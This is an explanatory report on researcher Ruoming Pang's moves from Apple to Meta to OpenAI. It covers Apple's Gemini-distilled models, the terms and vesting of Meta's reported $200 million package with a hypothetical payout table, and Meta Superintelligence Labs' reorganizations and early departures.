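The other three models run on servers. One handles most requests, and another creates and edits images. The third, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, handles the hardest tasks and runs on Nvidia chips in Google's data centers. Apple says the privacy guarantees there are the same as on its own servers. The main server model uses an improved version of the parallel tracks that Apple introduced in 2025, so at least part of the design dates from Pang's time.

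Apple's graders preferred the new main server model on 64.7% of text prompts and the 2025 model on 8.7%. For the small on-device model, the figures were 45.6% and 23.3%. These are large gains over Apple's earlier models, but they don't show how the new ones compare with other companies' models.

The extent of Google's contribution is disputed. AppleInsider, which is sympathetic to Apple, insisted after a briefing by Apple executives that the models contain no Gemini code. By its account, Apple trained them on its own data and then refined them by distillation from Gemini. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* also describes the whole family as distilled from Gemini models.

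The new models got some of their ability from Gemini through distillation, so AppleInsider's phrase "all-Apple" is inaccurate, but so is calling them Gemini under another name. Apple had used distillation before, but with its own larger models as teachers. It also wrote that all five new models began from "a common initial foundation", but didn't explain what that was.

Apple will let developers who use its software tools choose Claude or Gemini instead of its own models. In March 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Apple to Open Siri to Rival AI Assistants in Strategy Shift* reported a plan to connect Siri to assistants from several companies. Previously, Siri had worked only with ChatGPT.

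### Did Pang's exit cause the change?

Apple was interested in outside models long before it lost Pang in July 2025 and then some of his colleagues. The timing alone therefore doesn't show that these departures led Apple to turn to Google six months after Pang left. Fortune (2024) reported in June 2024 that Apple had reached a deal to put ChatGPT into the iPhone's software and was still talking to Google about Gemini. Siri began passing some questions to ChatGPT that December.

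Rockwell ordered his comparison of models after taking over Siri in March 2025, when Pang still led the team and nearly everyone in the table still worked there. The executives who ran the tests considered Apple's models inferior. Around the end of May, at least a month before the news of Pang's exit, Apple also canceled Swift Assist, a coding assistant for which his team had been building models. It decided to offer programmers ChatGPT and Claude instead.

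The talk of outside models probably also made people on the team more willing to leave. In Pang's case, this effect can't be separated from that of the money. Meta was offering more than $200 million, which might have tempted him away even if the team had been happy.

It is harder to dismiss the weaker claim that Apple was still undecided about using its own models and the departures settled the question. At the end of June 2025, Apple was still developing LLM Siri and had approved a budget of several billion dollars to run its own models in the cloud in 2026. Losing Pang, Gunter and Lee within weeks must have made the in-house option look riskier. But no report quotes an Apple executive giving this as a reason, and Apple said it chose Google for the quality of its technology.

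The best evidence that the exits mattered comes from Apple's on-device models. In 2024 OpenAI offered to train such models for Apple, but Apple wasn't interested. In June 2025 Apple still had no plans to replace its own, although engineers on Pang's team feared that using an outside model for Siri would lead to outside models for other features. A year later Apple was using Gemini to help train the on-device models too. That might reflect a weaker team. But it's equally possible that, once Apple had paid for access to Gemini, using it as a teacher model was cheaper and better than training a large one of its own, and Pang might well have made the same choice.

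## How a $200 million pay package pays out

Neither Pang's contract with Meta nor the amount he received is public. Nearly everything known about the contract's terms comes from Bloomberg's report of 9 July 2025, which other outlets summarized in slightly different ways.

### The reported terms

Bloomberg's unnamed sources said that Meta paid its MSL recruits a base salary, a signing bonus and Meta shares. 9to5Mac's *Meta offered Apple's head of foundation models more than $200M* quotes Bloomberg's report, which describes stock as "the weightiest part of the package" and the salary and bonus as often large cash payments. The bonus could be higher for recruits who had to give up valuable startup shares. That wouldn't apply to Pang, who came from a listed company, but he probably gave up some unvested Apple stock. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* reports that Meta's offers included compensation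 for such losses.

Most of Pang's pay depended on targets for Meta's share price and on how long he stayed, according to Shibu. MacRumors similarly mentions "performance milestones" and several years of employment. AppleInsider gives the example of a target that the share price rise by a certain percentage within a year, and adds that the stock vests over more than the usual four years. These last two details seem to describe MSL packages in general, so they may not both apply to Pang. But heise online's *Apple AI expert poached* reports that his own contract had performance targets and that he would get much less if he left early.

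"Performance" here could mean reaching a milestone or simply how the share price moves. A milestone condition is harsher, because an employee who narrowly misses the target may get none of the shares that depend on it. 9to5Mac's remark that Pang needed the stock to do well fits either meaning. None of these accounts mentions a technical target, such as finishing a model by a certain date.

The reports don't give the exact total, the number of years, the split between cash and stock, the vesting dates or the targets. US law requires listed companies to disclose what they pay their directors and top executives, but not what they pay someone in Pang's position. Meta, Apple and Pang all declined to comment to Bloomberg, according to *Zuckerberg Spends Big* (Ticong, 2025).

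Some outlets nevertheless called the whole sum a signing bonus. Sohail did so in the headline and text of *Meta’s Secret Of Successfully Hiring Apple’s AI Models Executive*, then listed salary, bonus and shares as parts of the package. TweakTown's *Meta paid an insane $200 million signing bonus* makes the same mistake. Its summary describes a signing bonus "including salary and stock options", but salary isn't part of a signing bonus.

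"Stock options" is probably also wrong, because the other accounts say shares or stock awards. An option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, so it is worth exercising only if the share price rises above that, whereas a restricted stock unit still has value after the share price falls. Meta's share price was lower when Pang left than when he joined, so he would have gained nothing by exercising options at the July 2025 price the week he left.

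### The dispute over Meta's offers

The confusion about signing bonuses began before Meta hired Pang. In mid-June 2025, Sam Altman said on his brother's podcast, *Uncapped*, that Meta had made "giant offers" to many people at OpenAI, with $100 million signing bonuses and even higher yearly pay.

This was hard to believe given Meta's usual pay. According to Gerut's *Former OpenAI researcher Lucas Beyer pours cold water* (2025), Meta's best-paid top executive in 2024, chief operating officer Javier Olivan, received $25.5 million. The median employee received $417,400. Spread evenly over four years, Pang's package would still be worth about twice Olivan's 2024 pay each year.

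Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, responded to Altman at a staff meeting on 26 June. *Meta’s Chief Technology Officer Says Sam Altman Is ‘Being Dishonest’* (Shibu, 2025) quotes his remarks, which leaked to The Verge. Bosworth accused Altman of suggesting that Meta was making such offers to "every single person", and said, "the market's hot. It's not that hot." He also said OpenAI was making counteroffers. But he conceded that Meta was paying a premium to fill a few leadership roles, and that the $100 million was "all these different things", not a sign-on bonus, as Wired reported.

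Bosworth was therefore disputing how many people got $100 million offers and what the money consisted of. He did not deny that Meta had made such offers.

Lucas Beyer, one of three researchers who moved from OpenAI's Zurich office to Meta that month, said it was "fake news" that they had received $100 million each. When someone on X suggested that Altman had named the figure to make other recruits feel underpaid, Beyer called it "a brilliant move". (Sohail turned Beyer's denial into a claim that he was still waiting for a $100 million bonus that Meta had promised.)

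Wired then published more detailed figures, which Siegler quotes at length in *Meta's 'Godfather' Offer*. Wired's sources said Meta had made OpenAI staff at least ten offers of up to $300 million over four years, with more than $100 million in the first year. The first year's stock would vest immediately. However, a source who knew the contracts said that nobody who had moved from OpenAI to Meta had received the $300 million offer.

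Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, told Wired that these statements were untrue. According to OODA Loop, he said people had misrepresented "the size and structure" of the packages and some had exaggerated "for their own purposes", but he gave no corrected figures.

Siegler concluded that Altman had been closer to the truth than Bosworth, which seems right about the amounts. Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg* (2025) relayed a later New York Times report that Meta would pay the researcher Matt Deitke $250 million over four years, with potentially up to $100 million in the first. Meta disputed the size of a still larger offer to Andrew Tulloch. The Wired and Times reports make it likely that Meta offered a few people around $100 million for their first year.

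Altman was probably wrong to call it a signing bonus. But the difference is small if the first year's stock vests at once, because the recruit can soon sell it.

### Meta's usual terms

Meta's ordinary contracts give some idea of how Pang's shares may have vested. *Facebook Salary Negotiation* (2022), a guide by Rora, a firm that negotiates pay for job candidates, quotes an engineer's offer letter. The shares vested quarterly over four years, on 15 February, 15 May, 15 August and 15 November. The engineer was also due a $95,000 signing bonus within 30 days of starting, but had to repay a prorated portion if they resigned before the first anniversary. Leaving after seven months would presumably mean repaying five twelfths of the bonus.

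Meta's stock grants generally have no one-year cliff. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Equity 101 for Software Engineers at Big Tech and Startups* lists Facebook among the public companies whose stock starts vesting immediately, and says cliffs are typical of private companies.

Meta has used the same schedule for much more senior people. In January 2026 it appointed Dina Powell McCormick president and vice chairman. Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) lists her terms as a $1 million salary, a $2 million signing bonus and $60 million in restricted stock units that vest quarterly over four years. A grant she received in May 2025, when she was a director, vests in sixteenths, according to the copy of the disclosure on OPI Insider (2025).

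Her vesting schedule helps in estimating how many instalments Pang could have received. She joined on 12 January, but her new shares begin to vest on 15 May, so she missed the February date. If Meta treated Pang the same way after he joined in July 2025, he would have missed the August date and received his first two instalments on 15 November and 15 February, the second only days before he left. No report says he delayed leaving to receive it.

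Powell McCormick's contract also provides that if Meta dismisses her without cause within two years, or she leaves for "good reason", she gets cash for the part of her earlier grant that would have vested in that time. Pang may have negotiated something similar, but such clauses don't normally cover people who resign to join a competitor.

### A hypothetical exit after seven months

Suppose a researcher's package consists of a $20 million signing bonus and $180 million in Meta stock, which vests in 16 equal quarterly instalments over four years. These numbers are invented, apart from the $200 million total and Meta's usual vesting schedule. *Mark Zuckerberg is determined to build an AI superteam* (Lutz, 2025) gives $480,000 a year as the most that Meta's software engineers earn in base pay. At that rate, seven months of salary on top of the package would add $280,000, too little to change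 the result.

Each instalment is worth $180 million divided by 16, or $11.25 million. After seven months, two instalments totalling $22.5 million have vested. With the bonus, the researcher has $42.5 million. If the ordinary repayment rule applies, the researcher repays Meta about $8.3 million of the bonus and keeps $34.2 million.

Other assumptions give quite different results. Amounts below are in millions of dollars before tax, and the last column assumes the researcher repays five twelfths of the bonus.

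| Assumption | Vested stock | With the full bonus | After repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of 16 instalments vest | 22.5 | 42.5 | 34.2 |
| Stock vests over five years instead of four | 18.0 | 38.0 | 29.7 |
| First instalment comes in August, so three vest | 33.8 | 53.8 | 45.4 |
| First year's stock vests immediately | 45.0 | 65.0 | 56.7 |
| Bonus is $50 million and stock $150 million | 18.8 | 68.8 | 47.9 |
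| One-year cliff, or all stock depends on unmet milestones | 0 | 20.0 | 11.7 |

The result ranges from less than $12 million to almost $69 million, or about 6% to 34% of the $200 million. The size of the bonus is the biggest unknown. Powell McCormick's bonus was a thirtieth of the value of her stock, and the same ratio would make the bonus in a $200 million package about $6 million. But Meta was competing harder for AI researchers, and Bloomberg's sources described the researchers' cash payments as significant.

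The cliff is the least likely assumption, given Meta's usual practice. Milestones are more plausible because several accounts of Pang's deal mention them, but they may have covered only part of his stock, and he might have met some before he left.

Siegler estimated that a Californian with this much income would owe just over half of it in tax, which would leave roughly $21 million of the $42.5 million.

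### What the share price changes

Meta promises an amount in dollars but converts it into a fixed number of shares around the start date. Tomlinson writes in *Things I've Learned About RSUs* that when he joined Facebook as an engineer in 2021, the company divided the value of his grant by the average share price of the month before. The value of each instalment then rose and fell with the share price.

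At $720 a share, close to Meta's price in July 2025, the $180 million in the example converts to 250,000 shares, or 15,625 per instalment. If the price is 20% higher when the first two instalments vest, they are worth $27 million instead of $22.5 million, and the researcher leaves with $47 million before any repayment. If it is 20% lower, they are worth $18 million and the total is $38 million. The total changes by only about 11% either way because $20 million of it is a cash bonus.

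Someone who stays the full four years has more at stake. A 20% change throughout would add or subtract $36 million.

Meta's share price fell during Pang's time there. Trading Economics' *Meta Stock Price Hits 4-week High* (2026) gives a price of $628.40 on 9 July 2026, 13.65% lower than a year earlier, which implies about $728 when Meta hired him. The shares closed at $785.23 on 15 August 2025, according to Stock Analysis' *Meta Platforms, Inc. (META)* (2025), but were down to $655.66 by 20 February 2026, around the time he left, according to AlphaQuery's *Meta Platforms, Inc. (META)* (2026).

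That is about 10% below the July 2025 price. If some of Pang's stock depended on the share price rising within his first year, as in AppleInsider's example, then when he left he was not on course to receive it. He wouldn't have received it by staying until July either, unless Meta measured the price on an earlier date or used an average that included months when the price was higher.

Meta has since published an extreme example of price targets, though for executives and not researchers. In 2026 it gave several executives stock options that pay out only if its shares reach targets ranging from $1,116.08 to $3,727.12, according to The Standard's *Meta boosts top executives pay with stock options*. Meta's shares were at $592.92 then, so even the lowest target required an 88% rise.

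*Meta's New Executive Pay Plan Ties Nearly $1 Billion to Stock Performance* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) compares these awards with Elon Musk's at Tesla, which also required the company to meet operational targets, whereas Meta's depend only on its market value. A researcher has little influence over that, since even an excellent model may not move the share price of a company that earns most of its money from advertising. If Pang's targets were of the same kind, they gave him a stake in Meta's success but did not measure his own work well.

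### What a rival would have to replace

A researcher who leaves after two instalments gives up the other 14. In the example, these are 218,750 shares, worth $157.5 million at the starting price. A rival would need $189 million to replace them if the share price had risen 20%, or $126 million if it had fallen 20%. At the actual price on 20 February 2026, they would be worth about $143 million, so a rival would need about $14 million less than at the starting price. It might also have to cover the $8.3 million bonus repayment.

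Shares in a private company are harder to sell, so the company may have to offer stock with a higher stated value to match a public company's offer. Rora reports that Meta discounted private companies' stock by 25% when comparing their offers with its own. At that discount, a private company such as OpenAI would need to offer about $191 million in shares to match $143 million in Meta's. A recruit who expects the private company to grow faster would accept less.

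A rival may not have to match the full amount. The remaining shares are worth $143 million only to someone who will stay at Meta for another three and a half years, and a researcher who is unhappy there may not expect to. Shares that depend on an unlikely milestone are worth even less. The rival can also spread its payments over several years, so it needs little of the money immediately.

The amount a new employer would have to replace shrinks as the shares vest. After three years in this example, only four instalments remain, worth $45 million at the starting price. To give the researcher the same financial reason to stay at that point, Meta has to grant more stock.

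## Meta to OpenAI, February 2026

Pang gave up a large part of his Meta package by leaving so early, and none of the reports on his exit quotes him on why. The evidence about his reasons is indirect and comes from what is known about his job, the changes around him at Meta, and a few details in The Information's report.

### Pang's job at Meta

Accounts of Pang's job from the beginning and end of his time at Meta don't obviously match. In August 2025, when Wang split MSL into four groups, The Information expected Pang to be one of several new leads in TBD Lab, which trains Meta's large language models. Capital Brief's *Meta splits AI division into four new groups in latest restructuring* relays this and names Jack Rae, Jiahui Yu, Hongyu Ren and Pei Sun as other expected leads. In February 2026, Pardesi wrote that Pang had overseen AI infrastructure for all of MSL.

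But Wang's August memo put Aparna Ramani, already the vice president for AI, data and developer infrastructure, in charge of MSL Infra. Built In's *Meta Is Shaking Up Its AI Division Again. Now What?* lists Amir Frenkel as her co-leader. According to Capital Brief, however, Bloomberg saw the memo and reported that Frenkel would work on "strategic MSL initiatives" and report to Wang. Neither account lists a post for Pang in MSL Infra.

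The most likely explanation is that Pang ran the systems TBD Lab used to train its models, while Ramani's group served many more teams. This fits the memo Field quotes, in which MSL Infra was to support research, products and AI development "across Meta", and TBD Lab was to concentrate on "training and scaling large models". Scaling means training bigger models on more data and more chips. Ramani's group might, for example, have supplied a working cluster, while Pang's engineers decided how to divide a model among the cluster's chips and how to resume training after a failure. Pang had managed the same kind of work at Apple.

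Pang could instead have taken over MSL Infra after August. That seems less likely, because Ramani was still Meta's vice president of engineering for AI infrastructure when she announced her departure on 14 April 2026, two months after his. Her title and the date come from a post by the AI startup TinyFish, which isn't a strong source. The post gives Meta's planned capital spending for 2026 as $60 billion to $65 billion, about half of what Meta had announced.

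*14 billion yuan can't keep him!* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives the most specific description of Pang's work. It says he worked on language systems with hundreds of billions of parameters and on spreading their training over many machines. It cites no source for this, but the description would suit a lead in TBD Lab.

Outlook Business' *OpenAI Hires AI Researcher that Meta Poached from Apple* (2026) attributes Meta's hiring of Pang to his expertise in small models that run on a device. His Apple team did build such models, but the job Meta gave him was an odd fit for that expertise.

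### Reorganizations and job cuts

The Information counted the August split as Meta's fourth AI restructuring in six months, so some of the upheaval predated Pang's arrival. During the hiring pause that month, Wang's staff met weekly to decide which jobs were critical enough to fill anyway, according to a memo that Field saw. Wang wrote on X that Meta was "only investing more and more" in MSL.

Bloomberg reported that the August plan included no layoffs, but The New York Times reported, according to Capital Brief, that Meta was considering shrinking its AI division, which had grown to thousands of people. On 22 October 2025, the Times reported that Meta was cutting 600 jobs at MSL. The division is usually estimated at 3,000 people, so Meta cut about a fifth of the jobs if that estimate dates from before the cuts, or a sixth if it dates from after them.

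Wang's statement is consistent with the job cuts, because a company can spend more on computers and a few expensive researchers while employing fewer people. CNBC reported at the time that the cuts affected FAIR, product teams and infrastructure staff but spared TBD Lab. If Pang worked in TBD Lab, his closest colleagues kept their jobs, but some of the people who supplied their computing systems lost theirs.

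The next big change came on 12 January 2026, about five weeks before Pang left. Meta launched Meta Compute, an organization to lead its data center construction, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *Meta Platforms creates new organization to lead its AI infrastructure buildout* (2026). Zuckerberg planned to build tens of gigawatts of computing capacity by 2030 and hundreds in the longer run. One gigawatt could power hundreds of thousands of homes, according to Fortune (2026).

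Two people run Meta Compute. Santosh Janardhan, a Meta veteran, kept responsibility for the data centers, custom chips, software and overall technical design. Daniel Gross, a co-founder of Safe Superintelligence who joined Meta in the summer of 2025, leads a new group that plans how much capacity Meta will need and makes deals with suppliers. Both now report directly to Zuckerberg, according to The Information's updated chart of Meta's leadership.

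Parekh quotes more of that article in *AI*. Gross had previously reported to Wang, so Wang lost a senior subordinate. Gross had nobody reporting to him yet and was advertising for people who knew about commodities, energy, semiconductors and prediction markets. The Information compared his plans to a trading desk that would protect Meta against swings in power and hardware prices.

None of this is close to Pang's specialty. Gross's group buys computing capacity, while Pang's software makes models train efficiently on capacity a company already has. Janardhan's duties overlap more with Pang's because they include software, but Janardhan had them before the change. No report on Meta Compute mentions Pang or says he lost any responsibilities to it.

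His specialty was in fact becoming more valuable to Meta. Parekh gives Meta's capital spending as $72.2 billion in 2025 and its forecast for 2026 as $115 billion to $135 billion. Unlike Microsoft and Google, Meta had no cloud business through which it could rent out computers it didn't need. Getting 1% more out of $115 billion of equipment would be worth $1.15 billion, more than five times the reported value of Pang's package. (Some of the money pays for buildings and for Meta's other businesses, so the real gain would be smaller.)

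### Who else left

Yann LeCun was the most famous person to leave Meta's AI division while Pang was there. He was the first director of FAIR and a pioneer of deep learning, the method behind nearly all current AI. In November 2025 he announced that he was leaving to found Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, and he left at the end of the year after more than a decade at Meta. He publicly criticized Wang's lack of experience with AI research, according to Observer's *Ruoming Pang, Meta’s $200M Superintelligence Hire, Jumps to OpenAI* (2026).

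Journalists often mention LeCun's exit alongside Pang's, but LeCun had reasons that Pang probably didn't share. LeCun had argued for years that large language models would not lead to human-level intelligence, Meta was now focusing mostly on them, and his lab had lost influence. Pang had built systems for training large language models at Apple, and at Meta he seems to have worked in the group that Zuckerberg favored most. Both men worked under Wang, so LeCun's complaint about Wang could have applied to Pang's situation, but there is no evidence that Pang agreed with it.

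Ahmad Al-Dahle, who had led Meta's generative AI organization, became chief technology officer of Airbnb in January 2026. He too had lost influence at Meta in August 2025, when Wang dissolved the AGI Foundations group he co-led.

Two other people left Meta around the same time as Pang. Mat Velloso led product development for MSL's developer platforms, the tools outside programmers use to build on Meta's models. He joined from Google DeepMind in July 2025, the same month Pang arrived, and announced his departure on LinkedIn around the week Pang left. Russ Salakhutdinov, a vice president for generative AI research, announced on 25 February that he was leaving after two years at Meta, according to Wallstreetcn. He is also a professor at Carnegie Mellon University and was previously Apple's director of AI research.

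Wallstreetcn called this an escalating exodus, and a rough calculation gives some support to that. In January, The Information listed more than 60 of MSL's top leaders and researchers. If 10% of a group that size left each year, one person would leave about every two months. Pang, Velloso and Salakhutdinov left or announced their exits within about ten days, although they may not all have been on the list.

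But Meta's vesting dates could explain why the exits came so close together. One is 15 February, so someone who decides in December or January to leave has a good reason to wait until just after it. Several people would therefore be likely to leave in the following days even if they had nothing else in common. No outlet compared these exits with those after Meta's other vesting dates, which would be a fair test of this explanation.

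The exits of people who did similar work to Pang are more worrying for Meta. Soumith Chintala, who led PyTorch, the AI framework Meta created and much of the industry uses, left for the startup Thinking Machines Lab in November 2025. Pang left in February and Ramani in April, so Meta lost three of its most senior people in AI software and infrastructure in about six months.

### What The Information reported

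On 25 February 2026, a Wednesday, The Information reported that OpenAI had hired Pang. Most other outlets relied on this report. Some of it has much better support than the rest:

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| OpenAI hired Pang | Confirmed by an OpenAI spokesperson |
| He left Meta the week before | Reported, no named source |
| OpenAI had recruited him aggressively for several months | Reported, no named source |
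| He oversaw AI infrastructure for MSL | Reported, no named source |
| He had described himself to colleagues as happy at Meta, with the infrastructure there in good shape | Reported, secondhand |
| OpenAI probably offered him a lot of money | Commentary by Observer |
| His exit is a setback for Zuckerberg's plans | Commentary by Observer |

Pardesi attributes only the hire to the spokesperson, while Wallstreetcn's wording suggests that the spokesperson also confirmed when Pang left Meta. Only the exact day he left is in doubt. If it was a working day, "the week before" would mean between 16 and 20 February. Business Today wrote that he also started at OpenAI that week and that OpenAI had not formally announced the hire. The company therefore seems to have confirmed it only when The Information asked.

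None of these reports contains a comment from Meta, so neither company has confirmed the claim about months of recruiting, although it is plausible. If the claim is true and "several months" means at least three, OpenAI was pursuing Pang by about mid-November, when he had been at Meta for about four months.

Pang's reported remark to colleagues is the only evidence of what he thought of Meta, and it is hard to interpret. Outlook Business doesn't date it, except to say that he made it before he left. He may have meant it in the autumn and changed his mind later, or he may have said it in February to be polite or to reassure the engineers he was leaving behind. If he was already negotiating with OpenAI, he also had a reason to hide any unhappiness from his colleagues.

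### Why he left

OpenAI may have made him a better offer. The months of recruiting support this more than any other explanation, since a company rarely pursues someone for that long without being willing to pay. Observer reasons the same way, but no one has reported what OpenAI offered. It's also unclear how much Pang thought he was giving up. Meta's share price had fallen by about 10% since he joined, and much of his pay reportedly depended on targets, so he may have valued the rest of his package at far less than the headline figure.

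Business Today rightly concluded that aggressive pay packages don't guarantee retention, but money may still have mattered to Pang. A package paid out over several years keeps someone only until another company offers more, and OpenAI may have done so. OpenAI's offer is not public, nor is whether Meta tried to match it, so it is unclear whether Pang left for more money.

The evidence that trouble at Meta drove Pang out is weak, though many commentators see his exit as a sign of such trouble. Observer, for example, places it in a "steady stream of departures" from MSL. In seven months Pang had seen a reorganization, a hiring pause, large job cuts and the creation of Meta Compute, and some of this probably bothered him. But the cuts apparently spared his group, and Meta Compute mostly dealt with other work. His reported remark also counts slightly against this explanation.

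The dates count against the narrower idea that Meta Compute prompted the move, because OpenAI had probably begun recruiting Pang at least two months before Zuckerberg announced the new organization. Pang could still have been undecided in January and taken the announcement as a bad sign, particularly if he had hoped for a larger role in infrastructure, though no report suggests he had hoped for one.

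Pang may also have preferred the work at OpenAI. In February 2026 Meta's new lab had not yet released a language model, while OpenAI already had some of the world's best models and hundreds of millions of users. Meta released the lab's first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April, about seven weeks after Pang left. Much of the software for training it must have existed when he left, which would fit his reported remark that the infrastructure was in good shape. He may have felt that he had finished the hardest part of the job. This is speculative, but it would explain how he could have been happy at Meta and still left.

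Pang's experience at Apple would have been useful to OpenAI. His team there had trained models in rented data centers on chips from three suppliers, which few engineers have managed on such a scale. *OpenAI Reshuffles Leadership Amid Data Center Strategy Reset* (Oladimeji, 2026) reports that in March 2026 OpenAI was moving toward renting more computing capacity from cloud providers. But no report gives his Apple experience as OpenAI's reason for hiring him.

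Using LinkedIn, The Information counted about 630 former Meta employees at OpenAI, about a fifth of the company's roughly 3,000 staff. They had their own Slack channel. This connection probably made OpenAI's recruiting easier, because former colleagues can vouch for a recruit and tell him frankly what the job is like. It can't explain why Pang in particular left, because everyone else at Meta had the same connection.

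On this evidence, OpenAI's appeal explains Pang's move better than dissatisfaction with Meta does. OpenAI reportedly pursued him for a long time, while the case that he was unhappy at Meta is based on what happened to other people.

### His role at OpenAI

In February OpenAI did not disclose Pang's title, responsibilities or pay. Observer wrote that he was "widely expected" to continue working on foundation models and superintelligence research, but didn't name anyone who expected it.

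CRN's *OpenAI 5 Huge Hires From Google, Meta, OpenClaw And ServiceNow In 2026* (2026), from around the middle of the year, lists Pang's position as "AI Model Leader, Technical Staff" but says he has no official title. "AI Model Leader" is probably CRN's own phrase. The same article lists Peter Steinberger, who created the AI agent OpenClaw, as "AI Agent Leader, Technical Staff", although his LinkedIn profile has only "Member of Technical Staff". AI companies give that title to engineers and researchers at many levels, so it indicates little about rank.

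CRN also wrote that Pang would work on foundation models and superintelligence research. It gave no source, and its wording is nearly the same as Observer's, so it may not be independent evidence. CRN misstated his previous job in the same article, calling him the head of MSL, which was Wang's position.

OpenAI has given its best-known infrastructure posts to people other than Pang. Sachin Katti, formerly Intel's chief technology and AI officer, joined in November 2025, and Bloomberg's *The Former Academic Guiding OpenAI's Trillion-Dollar AI Buildout* (2026) describes him as partly responsible for carrying out Altman's plans for new data centers. In March 2026 OpenAI divided its compute and infrastructure staff into three groups, one to design data centers, one to deal with cloud and chip companies, and one to run the facilities OpenAI uses. Oladimeji reports that Katti oversees the groups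 working on Stargate, OpenAI's data center project with Oracle and SoftBank.

Uday Ruddarraju joined OpenAI from Elon Musk's xAI in July 2025 and spent a year as head of compute and infrastructure. Morris reports in *OpenAI Promotes Compute Infrastructure Leader to CTO Role* that OpenAI then promoted him to chief technology officer for compute. Pang therefore didn't get the top infrastructure job, at least in name. No later report describes Pang's role more precisely.

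## Recruits who left Meta within months in 2025, and one who was promoted

Pang stayed at Meta for about seven months, but a few people left much sooner. On 27 August, eight weeks after Zuckerberg announced MSL, The Decoder's *Meta's superintelligence hires left for OpenAI after only a few weeks* (2025) relayed a Wired report that Ethan Knight and Avi Verma were returning to OpenAI after less than a month at Meta. A third researcher, Rishabh Agarwal, had announced his exit two days earlier. By 29 August, the Financial Times had reported that Shengjia Zhao, now MSL's chief scientist, had also nearly returned to OpenAI.

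News reports tended to treat these cases as one story about Meta failing to keep its expensive recruits. The details differ a lot:

| Researcher | Joined Meta | Left Meta | Next employer | Own public explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethan Knight | July or August 2025 | By 27 August 2025 | OpenAI | None |
| Avi Verma | Disputed, possibly never | By 27 August 2025 | OpenAI | None |
| Rishabh Agarwal | April 2025 | Last week of August 2025 | Not announced at the time | "a different kind of risk" |
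| Shengjia Zhao | June 2025 | Still there in May 2026 | None | None for the reported threat to leave |

### Ethan Knight

Knight is the only one of the four who certainly worked in TBD Lab and then quit. Meta spokesperson Dave Arnold confirmed to The Verge that Knight had left less than a month after joining. Field reported that, at the end of August, he was the only active member of the lab to have done so. His exact dates aren't public, but Zuckerberg announced the lab on 30 June, so Knight presumably arrived in July or August.

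Where he worked before Meta is less clear. The Decoder mentions an earlier job at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, while The National CIO Review's *Turnover Hits Meta’s New AI Division as Early Hires Exit* describes him as a recruit from OpenAI. Both call his move a return to OpenAI, so he may have gone from OpenAI to xAI, then to Meta.

Neither The Decoder nor Field gives a pay figure for Knight or Verma. Knight gave up nearly all of whatever Meta had promised him. Under Meta's usual terms, he would have had little or no vested stock after a month and would have had to repay most of any signing bonus. OpenAI may have offered him enough to make up for this, or he may have cared more about something else, but there is no way to tell without a figure for either offer.

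### Did Verma ever start at Meta?

The first reports differ on whether Verma ever started at Meta. Wired wrote that he had spent less than a month there, and the Financial Times counted him among the new staff who left after brief tenures, according to TipRanks' *Meta's AI hires disrupt company with swift exits, threats to leave*. But Business Insider reported that he withdrew before his official start date, according to The National CIO Review. Business Insider's source was a person familiar with the matter, according to Particle.news' *Meta’s Superintelligence Labs Faces Early Churn as New Hires Return to OpenAI*.

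Speaking for Meta, Arnold told The Verge that Verma and Agarwal had never started in roles at TBD Lab, but he didn't say whether Verma had started anywhere else at Meta. The Decoder took Arnold to mean that both men belonged to the wider MSL organization. In Field's article, however, the people in the wider organization are other employees, including one named Rohan Varma. The similar surnames may have caused a mix-up.

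Business Insider's version seems more likely because it is more specific and fits Arnold's statement. Wired's "less than a month" could also be roughly right if counted from the day Verma accepted Meta's offer.

If he never started, he was a recruit who changed his mind after accepting an offer, so his case isn't a failure of retention. OpenAI might have persuaded him to stay during the weeks between his acceptance and his start date, but no report describes such an effort.

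### Rishabh Agarwal

Agarwal joined Meta's existing AI organization in April 2025, more than two months before Zuckerberg reorganized it into MSL. The American Bazaar wrote that he had joined the superintelligence team five months before he left, but the team was only eight weeks old when he left.

Agarwal said he worked on post-training for "thinking", or reasoning, models. According to LatestLY's *Rishabh Agarwal, Ex-Google AI Researcher, Leaves Meta Superintelligence TBD Lab*, this included bringing an "8GB" model (he probably meant 8 billion parameters) close to the performance of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger Chinese reasoning model. Meta still had no reasoning model of its own, so his work was close to what the company most needed.

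He is the only one of the three leavers who publicly explained why he left. On Monday 25 August he wrote on X that this was his last week at Meta. After seven and a half years at Google Brain, DeepMind and Meta, he "felt the pull to take on a different kind of risk". He said the decision was tough, given the lab's "talent and compute density", and called the pitch from Zuckerberg and Wang compelling. He also said he was following Zuckerberg's own advice that, in a fast-changing world, the biggest risk is not taking any.

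This sounds like someone who wanted to leave large companies, perhaps for a startup, though The American Bazaar called his next step "undisclosed". The Decoder suggested other possible reasons, such as doubts about Meta's technical direction or resentment of the pay gap between existing staff and new recruits. There is no evidence for either, although people rarely complain about pay in a public farewell, and resentment is plausible because he joined just before the very large offers began.

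Agarwal also wrote that he had decided "not to continue with" TBD Lab, which suggests he was already in it, whereas Arnold said he never started there. Wang had sent his memo on the four new groups only six days before Agarwal's post, so Agarwal may have had a place in the lab but not formally taken it up.

Business Today's *Here's why Meta's $1 million AI star scientist quit Superintelligence Lab* (2025) says Agarwal joined with "a million-dollar salary", without attributing the claim to anyone. Asianet Newsable's *Hired at Million-Dollar Salary, AI Researcher Rishabh Agarwal Exits Meta’s Superintelligence Team* (2025) states the salary as fact in its headline, but the article says he "allegedly" accepted it. Even if the figure is right, it is much less than Meta was offering some engineers by June, so his exit is poor evidence about whether enormous pay packages keep people.

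### Meta's explanation of the exits

Business Insider counted at least eight people who had left MSL in less than two months, including researchers, engineers and a senior product leader. Most were veterans who had helped build Meta's core AI infrastructure. According to TipRanks' *Employees depart Meta Superintelligence Labs months after launch, BI reports*, a Meta spokesperson replied that "some attrition is normal for any organization of this size" and that most of those leaving had been at the company for years.

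Particle.news summarizes Meta's position differently, as a claim that such churn is normal during an intense recruiting cycle. A large organization always loses some people, but a hiring drive adds to those losses because some recruits regret accepting an offer or get a better one.

The argument from size is correct for MSL as a whole. At 10% annual turnover, an organization of about 3,000 people would lose about 50 every two months. Journalists counted only eight, so they must have included only the people they had heard of.

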